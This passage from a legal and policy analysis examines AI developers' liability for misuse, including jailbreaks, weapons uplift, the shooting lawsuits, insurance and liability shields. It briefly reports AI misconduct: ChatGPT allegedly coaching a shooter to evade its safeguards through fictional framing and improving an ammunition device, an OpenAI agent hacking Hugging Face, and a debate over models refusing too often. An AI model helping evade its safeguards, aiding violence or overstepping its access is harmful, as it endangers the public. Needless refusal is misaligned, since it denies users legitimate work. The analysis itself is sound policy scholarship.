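But foreseeability is flexible, and judges sometimes call a harm unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair. Some courts have openly shielded gun makers from suits over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. Other states have treated gun makers differently, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect similar variation for AI, so a developer's liability could depend as much on which state's law applies as on the quality of its filter.

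#### Damages

Courts readily award compensation for death and bodily injury. They often reject claims for purely financial loss, so a restaurant that lost its customers during the outbreak would probably get nothing. A jailbreak that led to no injury would give nobody a negligence claim, however dangerous it was. The European Commission, by contrast, could in principle fine a company for a weak filter before anyone got hurt.

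Juries can add punitive damages if the defendant showed reckless indifference to other people's safety. An email showing that a manager read a jailbreak report and decided to delay the fix until after the next launch might be enough. A documented effort to fix the problem would make punitive damages much less likely.

### Custom, standards and statutes as evidence

Juries need something to compare a developer's conduct with, and the obvious choice is what other companies do, but following industry practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held a tugboat company responsible for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, although radios were not yet standard in the trade. Courts still generally treat a failure to follow industry custom as strong evidence of negligence, but a company that follows custom can lose if the whole industry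 is too lax. A developer therefore could not defend a weak biology filter simply by showing that other developers' filters were just as weak.

Choi thinks the more lenient rule that courts apply to doctors might suit AI better. Courts judge doctors by the accepted customs of their profession, and a doctor who follows a respected minority school of thought has taken due care. The same rule would let AI developers take different approaches, which is useful because methods change quickly and experts disagree. But it would also protect a developer that tested its filter in an accepted but ineffective way.

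A published standard is more useful in court if it is specific. Choi complains that the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment". The EU's Code of Practice is somewhat more specific. It does not bind an American court, but the families' lawyers could use it to show that most leading US developers had agreed safeguards must withstand deliberate attack. They would also try to obtain the developer's report on the model to the AI Office, because it has to describe the filter's limitations. The developer might use the same report to show how carefully it had tested the filter.

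Breach of a statute can be even stronger evidence. If the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, a court may treat the breach as negligence in itself, a doctrine called negligence per se. In California, the breach creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can try to rebut. Suppose the developer had promised in its SB 53 framework to repair universal jailbreaks within 14 days. Taking six weeks would then have broken state law, and the families could argue that legislators made companies follow their frameworks in order to prevent catastrophes like this one. The developer would answer that SB 53 is a disclosure law that sets no standard of care and that only the attorney general can enforce it. It is hard to predict who would win. Failing to publish a transparency report would help the families' case much less, because they would struggle to show that the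 failure caused any deaths.

Obeying the law is normally necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, unless a legislature has decided otherwise. A developer that met every duty in SB 53 could still lose a negligence suit.

Existing lawsuits suggest how both sides would use a company's records. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him, claims that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI replies that the model passed thorough testing, and cites its published safety scorecard. In every case Ramakrishnan found, the developer said that it had taken reasonable precautions. No developer in those cases argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

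This gives companies a reason to test their safeguards, but also a reason to avoid learning about dangers. Ramakrishnan warns that a test that reveals a danger becomes evidence that the company knew about it, and may expose the company to punitive damages. In the imagined case, a developer with no bug bounty would never have received the damaging report. The families could argue that failing to run one was careless, but they would need to show that reasonable developers do. The threat of a lawsuit therefore encourages testing most where testing is already customary. Outsiders would also struggle to discover what a company had chosen not to look for. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) observes that the practices of frontier developers are often highly opaque. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best available liability rule, but concludes that it is not enough on its own and that regulators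 or neutral experts must check whether developers are investigating the risks.

### Design-defect claims

The families could also claim that the model was a defective product. In many states they would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. The obvious example would be a rival's stronger filter. The evidence would be much the same as for breach. Choi notes that most product liability law now depends on what was reasonable, although lawyers often call it strict.

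Some courts ask instead whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. That test fits misuse badly, since the attacker got what he wanted from the model and his victims had never used it. Ramakrishnan proposes a related rule within negligence. Under it, a case would go to a jury without further proof of carelessness if the model behaved in a way closely analogous to a crime, or plainly fell short of what people can legitimately expect of it. It is uncertain whether a jailbreak would qualify, because a human expert whom the attacker had tricked into helping might have committed no crime.

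It is also unclear whether an AI model is a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that the most common answer was that software is not a product unless it comes inside a physical object. A model that the company's staff adjust continually looks more like a service. A government could avoid the question by suing for public nuisance, which is a claim about harm to a whole community. RAND's primer also covers these claims.

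### The argument over strict liability

Under strict liability, the families would not need to prove carelessness. Courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, which can cause serious harm even when everyone is careful. Law professors Gabriel Weil and Keith Porcaro want courts to treat advanced AI the same way.

Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that negligence law fails in the case that matters most. If a developer does all the standard testing and someone then jailbreaks the model, he thinks a court is unlikely to find the developer liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards probably would not hold. After a car crash, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects them to ask, similarly, whether a developer took the usual precautions, not whether it should have released the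 model. A company that had to pay for the harm even if it had taken the usual precautions would have a reason to act on what it privately knows about its safeguards, and to hold the model back if they are not good enough.

Weil also wants punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller harms that reveal a developer was risking an uninsurable disaster. He calculates that if 1,000 such cases occurred for every disaster, these awards could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten cases per disaster, they probably would not be enough. Biological weapons may be closer to ten, because a failed attempt in a private laboratory might injure nobody and never reach a court.

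In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, written after OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face, Porcaro (2026) argues for strict liability, focusing on cyberattacks. Developers themselves describe their safeguards as imperfect, so some risk remains however careful they are. Strict liability would spare judges and juries from deciding what counts as reasonable care in a fast-changing field, and large payments might encourage better safeguards. Under his proposal, victims could recover their whole loss from either the company hosting the model or the person using it. He concedes that courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for physical harm, whereas most hacking causes financial loss or data theft. A pathogen would cause physical harm, so its victims would not face this obstacle.

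Ramakrishnan replies with his own example, in which a model teaches a beginner to program so well that the student can steal from someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay simply for teaching well. Society gains from millions of people learning to program, but the developer collects only part of that gain. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would make the model refuse far too often. Weil has suggested subsidies to make up for this, but Ramakrishnan answers that even a generous general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to refuse any particular request that might end in a lawsuit.

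A narrower rule would cover only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Much of this objection would then not apply, since few customers need that help and the company can verify those who do. Ramakrishnan accepts that designing pathogens could count as abnormally dangerous, but raises legal obstacles. Courts have generally refused to apply strict liability to those who sell dangerous things rather than use them. Once many companies offer a capability, a court may also decide that it is too common to be abnormal. And the line would be hard to draw in cybersecurity, where tasks range gradually from finding flaws in simple code to attacking a power grid. That last objection is much weaker for biological weapons.

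He also thinks Weil is wrong about negligence. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could similarly find that releasing a model was careless in itself. This answers Weil only in part, because a general-purpose model is useful to almost all its users, and families would find it much harder to show that it was too harmful for anyone to use.

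The liability rule affects which safeguards are worth paying for. Under negligence, a thorough test report can protect a developer after its filter has failed. Under strict liability it would not, so the developer could save money only by making attacks less likely or less harmful. For weapons filters, this is a good argument for Weil's side. Ramakrishnan's best counterargument is that a company has no financial reason to take extra care against a disaster that would bankrupt it however careful it had been.

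### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has already adopted a form of strict liability that covers AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems that run on a company's own servers, as a product. Individuals, but not businesses, can claim for death, injury and damage to their private property. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

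A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if it refuses. They will also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, so victims might try to rely on a breach of the AI Act. If a case is so technical that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect was likely.

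However, the directive is hard to apply to deliberate misuse. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and the directive's recitals give an inattentive machine operator and children as examples of misuse but do not mention terrorists. The recitals also state that information is not a product, so a developer could argue that instructions for growing a pathogen are only information.

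The victims' better argument is that the filter was defective. According to the recitals, a security weakness that a third party exploits can make a product defective, and the third party's actions do not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. A jailbreak is quite like such a weakness. The main difference is that a hacker normally uses a security flaw against the product's owner, while a jailbreaker is the customer and harms someone else.

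Developers can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge then available. This test applies for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so a developer that received a report of the jailbreak and kept running the model could hardly use the defence. European courts have not yet applied these rules to a jailbreak. If they treat a jailbreak like a security flaw, how quickly developers fix it will matter a good deal in Europe too.

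### Free speech and platform immunity

An American developer would probably try to end the case before a jury heard evidence about its filter. It might invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. This defence is weak because the model writes the answers itself, and Choi reports substantial doubts that the law applies. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* adds that Section 230 does not protect software in general.

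The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against readers who sued the publisher of a mushroom guide after relying on it and becoming severely ill. A developer could argue that its model's answers deserve the same protection as a book. The families would cite *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), in which another appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers, while a developer that built a filter to stop weapons builders plainly had no such intention.

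Courts have only begun to apply these principles to chatbots. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused a request by Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to AI characters, to dismiss product liability, wrongful death and other claims against it on First Amendment grounds (Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) summarises the decision). One trial judge's early ruling does not settle the question, and FIRE, a free-speech group, supported an appeal in a *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). Families in a weapons case would do best to argue that the developer failed to run an adequate filter, because that claim concerns the company's conduct rather than the ideas its model expressed.

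### The shooting lawsuits

The closest real cases concern two mass shootings. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University (FSU). Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court. Her *Complaint* also names the accused gunman, who has pleaded not guilty, as a defendant. She alleges that he asked ChatGPT when the area around the student union was busiest, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. She argues that OpenAI should have built the model to alert someone when police might need to investigate. CyberScoop quotes her claim that the questions, taken together, made his plan apparent. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed another suit in August 2026 (Cross 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

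OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a suit over the Florida State University (FSU) shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A developer would raise the same defences, lack of foreseeability and lack of duty, in a weapons case. OpenAI also appears to rely on free speech, since a widow has filed a reply on that point (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Florida has also opened a criminal investigation, and its separate consumer-protection suit against OpenAI has gone back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

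The second shooting was in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, when an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself. Seven victims and relatives sued OpenAI in California in April. Teachers, students and a principal filed 30 more suits in September, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation.

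According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), the plaintiffs' central allegation is that OpenAI's automated system flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence about eight months before the attack, and that the company's leaders overruled a safety team that recommended telling the police. OpenAI admits that it closed the account. The shooter then opened another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police, but the company disputes the plaintiffs' account of who made that decision.

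British Columbia also sued on 21 September, making the same allegation about the rejected recommendation (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

Three days earlier, OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' suits. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company argues the cases belong in British Columbia, because the witnesses and records are there and its courts are best placed to judge questions about local policing, schools and gun laws. If the judge agrees, the suits could leave California without any decision on what an AI developer owes to the victims of its users.

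In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all the chat logs sealed and ordered their release on 8 December. She held back the conversations that involved advice on making explosives or other weapons, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Neither court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI owed a duty to the victims or caused their deaths.

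### How closely the shootings resemble weapons uplift

In both kinds of case, a person commits a deliberate crime after getting help from a model, so the courts will face the same questions about duty and foreseeability. The Tumbler Ridge case may also have involved help with a weapon part. In November, the magazine Mother Jones, relying on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT advised the shooter on how to get around its safeguards by presenting her plans as fiction, and that it suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer.

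A weapons case would differ most on causation. A gunman can find out when a campus is busy without a chatbot, and OpenAI can plausibly argue that he would have attacked anyway. A novice who wants to grow a dangerous pathogen may need many answers that he could not find or understand alone. Families in a weapons case might find it easier to prove that the model made the attack possible, especially if the developer's own tests had found substantial uplift.

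The cases also differ in what the company knew. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say that OpenAI's staff had read a particular person's plans and chosen not to call the police. In the imagined weapons case, the developer knew that its filter had a hole but not who was exploiting the hole. A ruling that OpenAI should have warned the police would give developers a strong reason to spend more on monitoring, account checks and referrals to police, but much less reason to make a biology filter harder to break. A decision about the weapons advice itself, or about how easily the shooter got around the safeguards, would be a better guide to how a court might treat a jailbreak.

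## How much legal exposure is worth to a developer: fines, damages and insurance

A company deciding whether to build a stronger filter can compare the filter's cost with what it would save in fines and damages. That saving is usually much smaller than the benefit to the public, because victims may lose in court and a company cannot pay out more than it has. Nobody has measured the probabilities, but a worked example shows which matter most.

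### The company's calculation

The legal saving from a safeguard is the fall in expected damages plus the fall in expected fines, where "expected" means the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. For a disaster caused by misuse, the expected damages in one year are:

p × q × min(H, A)

Here p is the chance that the disaster happens that year, q is the chance that a court then holds the company liable, H is the harm in dollars and A is the company's assets. The last term is the smaller of H and A.

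Every input in this example is an assumption. Extra safeguards cost $200 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. Society's expected gain is 0.0005 × $500 billion, or $250 million a year, so the safeguards are worth building. The company can pay at most its $100 billion in assets and has a 30% chance of losing in court if the disaster happens. The safeguards therefore reduce its expected damages by only 0.0005 × 0.3 × $100 billion, or $15 million a year, and building them would leave it $185 million a year worse off if damages were all it considered.

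Now suppose the company could spend $5 million a year on documentation, such as fuller test records and a written justification for each release. Its lawyers expect this to cut the chance of losing in court from 30% to 20%. If the company keeps its old safeguards, the documentation saves it 0.001 × 0.1 × $100 billion, or $10 million, which is twice what it costs, but makes the public no safer. It also reduces the company's financial incentive to adopt the new safeguards, which would now save $10 million instead of $15 million.

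EU fines could in principle make up the missing $185 million. If the company's turnover is $40 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is $1.2 billion, so better safeguards would have to cut the yearly chance of that fine by about 15 percentage points. SB 53 adds little incentive because its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even if the safeguards prevented a maximum penalty that was otherwise certain, they would recover only 0.5% of their cost for each violation.

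### Which conclusions survive other assumptions

The assumed assets and turnover are close to Anthropic's. Mowshowitz reports that the company has $131 billion on hand, which would raise the saving from $15 million to about $20 million. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) gives quarterly revenues totaling $33.1 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter only matched the third, the year's total would be about $50 billion and the maximum EU fine about $1.5 billion. The safeguards would then have to cut the chance of that fine by about 12 percentage points.

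The probabilities are much less certain, so the table varies them, along with the company's assets and the size of the disaster. In every row, the safeguards still cost $200 million and halve the chance of disaster, and the documents cost $5 million and cut the chance of losing in court by 10 percentage points. The last column assumes the company keeps its old safeguards.

| Assumption changed | Society's gain from safeguards | Company's saving from safeguards | Company's saving from documents |
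|---|---|---|---|
| None | $250 million | $15 million | $10 million |
| Company can pay the full $500 billion | $250 million | $75 million | $50 million |
| Chance of losing in court is 90% | $250 million | $45 million | $10 million |
| Both of the above | $250 million | $225 million | $50 million |
| Disaster is ten times as likely | $2.5 billion | $150 million | $100 million |
| Disaster costs $50 billion | $25 million | $7.5 million | $5 million |

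The company saves less than society gains in every row. Its saving as a share of society's gain is q × min(H, A) ÷ H, which is 6% under the original assumptions. The share would reach 100% only if the company were certain to lose in court and able to pay in full. Punitive damages could raise the share, but only until they reach the most the company can pay.

The result that the safeguards lose the company money is less robust. They pay for themselves in the fourth row, where the company is rich and very likely to lose in court, and they would also do so if they were cheap. Suppose a team that repairs jailbreaks faster costs $5 million a year and cuts the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.08%. The company's expected damages fall by $6 million, so the threat of damages alone justifies hiring the team. Filters against biological and chemical weapons need much less computing power than they did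 in early 2025, so the same legal exposure can now justify more protection.

The advantage of documentation depends most on how far records would sway a court, which nobody knows. A company's assets and the size of the disaster hardly affect the comparison, because they multiply both savings equally. Under the original assumptions, the documentation programme loses money if it cuts the chance of losing in court by less than five percentage points. It could even raise that chance if the records showed a weakness that nobody had fixed. Good records may also require real testing, which can lead engineers to fix what they find.

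### Fines and lost sales in Europe

Better safeguards can cut the chance of the maximum fine by 15 points only if that chance starts at 15% or more. The European Commission had not announced formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by early December 2026, so a company could reasonably put its yearly chance of the maximum fine well below 15%. If fines were usually smaller, safeguards would have to cut the chance of one by more, about 62 points if the usual fine were a quarter of the maximum, or $300 million.

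Documents may also reduce this risk by helping the company show that it was not negligent. To pay for itself, the $5 million programme would need to cut the chance of the maximum fine by less than half a percentage point.

The Commission's power to restrict a model's sale may be a bigger threat to a developer than the 3% fine. If a fifth of the company's $40 billion turnover came from the EU, three months off the EU market would cost it $2 billion in revenue. The lost profit would be smaller, but customers might not come back. SB 53 gives California no comparable power.

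### Disasters larger than the company

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. A company with $100 billion loses the same amount in a $100 billion disaster as in a $500 billion one, so it has no financial reason to prevent the extra harm. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that does $500 billion of harm. Better monitoring wouldn't make the attack less likely, but it would stop the attacker sooner and limit the harm to $200 billion. This would save society an average of $300 million a year but save the company nothing, because a $200 billion disaster would still bankrupt it.

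*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites strong evidence from environmental cases that companies take less care when they could not pay for the damage. It also describes an opposite effect, in which a company close to insolvency may spend more on prevention because the money would otherwise go to its victims. This second effect matters little for disasters as rare as the one in the illustration.

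In 2025 Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most he thinks insurers would cover for one company. He thought a bill that size might bankrupt startups, though Anthropic was among the most likely to raise more money. His figures are now out of date, since Williams reports that Anthropic had more cash by the end of June 2026 than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway.

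A $500 billion bill would still be far beyond Anthropic's means, and victims might not get all of its cash, because suppliers with broken contracts would compete with them in a bankruptcy. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, while Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, uses $441 billion for its commitments.

Trout doubts that insolvency is the main reason developers spend too little on preventing disasters. He thinks Sam Altman or Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion. He gives more weight to the race for market share and to rivals' ability to copy safety research without paying for it. His claim about Altman and Musk rests on intuition, but the table partly supports him, since removing the limit on what the company can pay raises its saving to only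 $75 million, still far below the cost of the safeguards.

Bankruptcy would also cost the owners all the profits they hoped to make later, so they may stand to lose much more than the company's current assets. Some companies also have duties beyond profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Its directors therefore have legal room to spend more than the calculation justifies, though the duty does not specify how much.

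Managers may also respond less than the calculation implies. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, argued in Hyperdimensional in 2025 that liability only weakly motivates companies to prevent extreme disasters, because the possible costs are so large that managers tend not to think about them.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Trout identifies three kinds of policy that might pay out after an AI accident. Technology errors and omissions insurance covers mistakes in a company's services, such as a bug that its model wrote into a customer's code. General liability insurance covers bodily injury and property damage, which could arise when a model runs inside a physical product. Some cyber policies might cover a security hole that a model created.

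Few of these policies mention AI, so an insurer could argue that it never agreed to cover a particular loss. Courts tend to interpret ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour, and brokers told researchers they expected existing policies to cover most AI losses seen so far. Insurers have started to remove the ambiguity by writing AI exclusions into their contracts.

Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Those exclusions would apply to a radiological weapon and many attacks on a power grid. He does not list biological weapons, but an insurer might classify a biological attack as war-like, and policies also cap the payout on any one claim.

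The insurance industry could not absorb the disaster in the illustration anyway. US property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion for all the risks they cover, so a $500 billion claim would use up almost half of it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that insurers may also lack the expertise to cover such harm.

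Even much smaller losses can exceed a developer's insurance. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit, and the cost of insuring its directors against lawsuits is rising. None of this concerns weapons, but it makes it unlikely that insurers would cover most of Anthropic's costs from a misuse disaster.

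Trout limits his argument to accidents and leaves out deliberate misuse, because people can't insure themselves against the consequences of attacks they intend to commit. But a developer whose weak filter let the attacker through was at most careless, and a policy without a relevant exclusion might cover it. It is still uncertain how far Trout's conclusions apply to misuse.

### When insurance makes a company safer

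Insurance can make a company less careful, because someone else pays for part of the harm. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers have several ways to counter it:

- They can leave the company to pay the first part of any loss.
- They can charge careless companies more.
- They can inspect the company and make cover depend on specific precautions.
- They can refuse to pay if the company broke the terms of its policy.

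Insurance improves safety only if the benefits of these measures outweigh the harm from moral hazard. Trout thinks this is most likely for rare disasters that hurt outsiders, because customers do little to punish a company for neglecting these risks. A yearly premium also makes managers pay now for the risk of a disaster that might happen long after they have left. In one of his examples, car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safer technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash.

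Insurers' record is mixed, though. Critics cited by Trout found that some insurers underpriced risk to win customers, failed to coordinate, or encouraged policyholders to avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. An insurer of the last kind might encourage a developer to buy the $5 million documentation programme instead of the better safeguards.

Lower premiums alone would not persuade the company in the illustration to adopt the better safeguards. If an insurer agreed to pay up to $20 billion, its expected payout would be 0.001 × 0.3 × $20 billion, or $6 million a year. The better safeguards would halve that, so even an insurer that could judge them perfectly would lower the premium by only about $3 million, while the safeguards cost $200 million.

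Conditions on cover could be much more powerful. An insurer might refuse to cover a model until independent experts had spent a set number of hours attacking its filter. But the developer could go without insurance unless the law required it. Trout therefore proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, ideally from one specialised insurer that the developers own together. He would not let a company meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owns. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, although his employer did not fund the research.

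One precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, which led to pools, funded by nuclear companies, that pay once a plant's own insurance runs out (PPC Land, 2026). The pools paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. According to Weil, scientists broadly agree on which rules prevent nuclear accidents, but not on which rules would prevent AI disasters. Weil warns that if the government covered the largest AI losses without such rules, developers would have even less reason to prevent them.

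### SB 3444 and the value of a liability shield

In February 2026 Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, which would have removed most of a developer's exposure to damages for the worst disasters. The bill covered events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a CBRN weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer could therefore have been liable for an attack below these thresholds but immune from claims over a larger one.

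The developer would have qualified only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model. The protocol had to describe the developer's safeguards and their evaluation, but the developer could redact parts of it, and nobody would have audited it independently. The developer would have kept its protection even if an expert could break its filter in minutes, unless releasing the model with that filter was reckless.

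A developer could also comply with the bill by agreeing to follow the safety requirements adopted under the EU AI Act's provision on codes of practice, or by giving a US federal agency access to its models for testing. Either option might have involved more scrutiny than publishing documents. But OpenAI had already signed the EU Code, so the first option might have required little more of the company.

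Under the original assumptions, the company's expected damages are $30 million a year. If the shield cut the chance of losing in court from 30% to 1%, it would save the company $29 million a year, almost twice what the real safeguards save. With the shield in place, those safeguards would save only $0.5 million a year.

OpenAI testified in favour of the bill, arguing that states should avoid a patchwork of inconsistent rules and move towards a national standard. More broadly, Ball points out that COVID-19 vaccines and SpaceX's rocket launches both benefited from liability waivers, and he worries that lawsuits could slow software innovation. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes two law professors who thought this bill demanded far too little in return. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law does not usually limit liability for highly dangerous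 activities to cases of intent or recklessness. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

The shield soon lost political support. Cunningham himself said in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief. In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in writing that it did not support the shield. The company said it had backed the bill for other reasons and that people had mistaken its silence on the shield for approval, according to the newsletter Transformer (quoted in Miller (2026), *It’s just a bill*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, which became the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The bill passed with broad support, according to Edinger (2026), *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (ABC7 Chicago (2026), *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*).

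A safe harbour can reward stronger safeguards rather than paperwork. Ball has suggested protecting companies that accept a central regulator, or that meet best practices set by the industry or a standards body. A standard could require a filter to withstand 200 hours of attack by independent experts, so a developer would have to build a stronger filter to qualify for protection. But a safe harbour is worth at most the liability it removes. In the illustration, that is $30 million a year, which would pay for the faster repair team but not for the $200 million safeguards.

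### What companies' lobbying reveals

OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is weak evidence that it valued limiting its liability. The company may have supported the bill for the reasons it gave, and testifying takes little effort, so its testimony doesn't show how much it valued limited liability. Its retreat suggests that it was unwilling to face much public anger to get that protection. In a poll cited by Secure AI, an advocacy group, 90% of Illinois respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability.

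Anthropic opposed the bill from the start, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that obeying a federal AI law should not give a company immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability under state law. This would rule out Ball's compromises as well as SB 3444, at least as a defence to state claims.

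That position could cost Anthropic a great deal if someone used Claude in an attack. The company may sincerely believe that liability makes the industry safer, and it may also expect to benefit from liability itself. If its safeguards are stronger than its rivals', victims would find it harder to prove that Anthropic was negligent, and lawsuits would hurt its competitors more. Anthropic also gave up little by opposing SB 3444, which Secure AI's policy director gave only a slim chance of passing.

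The two companies also differ on fines. When OpenAI still backed SB 3444, it said it would work with states on penalties similar to those in California and New York, where the maximum for a first violation is $1 million. Anthropic wants penalties to rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. It gives no percentage, but even 0.5% of $40 billion in revenue would be $200 million, as much as the safeguards in the illustration cost in a year. Most of the penalties it proposes are for failing to test, publish or report, so a company that did all three could avoid them even if its filter was weak. Anthropic also lists fines for releasing models with "inadequately mitigated risks", but only as one option for lawmakers to consider.

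## How to tell whether the law caused the investment

A law caused an investment if the company would have spent less, or spent later, without the law. Nobody can observe the same company without the AI Act, so any judgement has to rest on indirect evidence: when companies launched their safeguards, how one company's legal and voluntary documents differ, how companies under different obligations differ, and what reasons companies give.

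It is also hard to give the law a percentage of the credit when a company has several motives. Suppose a filter costs $100 million, and a company expects it to prevent $70 million of reputational damage and $40 million of fines and legal damages. The company builds the filter because the total saving is $110 million, but it would not build it for either saving alone, so both the law and reputation were necessary. If the reputational saving were $120 million, the company would build the filter even without the legal saving. The law would then not have changed the decision, although a manager could still truthfully name it as a reason.

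### Timing

The simplest test is to set safeguard launches beside legal dates. The table relies mainly on what each company published about its own models.

| Date | Safeguards | Law |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its voluntary safety policy | EU legislators are negotiating the AI Act |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini launch with a monitor for biological and chemical weapons requests; Meta releases Llama 4 for download, with optional filters | The third draft of the Code is a month old |
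| May 2025 | Anthropic puts its weapons filters on Claude Opus 4 | The Code is still a draft |
| July 2025 | OpenAI strengthens its biology safeguards for ChatGPT Agent | The final Code appears |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind adds precautions against CBRN misuse to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think; xAI describes filters for weapons requests to Grok 4 | The AI Act's duties begin |
| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes its Frontier Compliance Framework | SB 53 takes effect on 1 January |
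| June 2026 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 with its strongest cyber filters, then adds another | The US government imposes and lifts export controls |
| August 2026 | OpenAI slows the release of Astra over cyber risk | The Commission gains the power to fine |
| November 2026 | Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | The Commission is assessing answers from OpenAI and Anthropic |

Anthropic's filters came about seven weeks before the final Code. By then the company had seen three drafts of it, so it could have been preparing for the EU's rules. SB 53 is a less likely influence, because in May 2025 the bill dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Senator Wiener did not add the duty to publish safety frameworks until July.

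Anthropic might have launched the filters in May to prepare for the Code, but worry about an attack would explain the date equally well. The company had promised in 2023 to add safeguards once its models reached certain levels of capability. Its safety team's bioweapon warning, which Bloomberg Businessweek reported, had reached Amodei three months before the launch.

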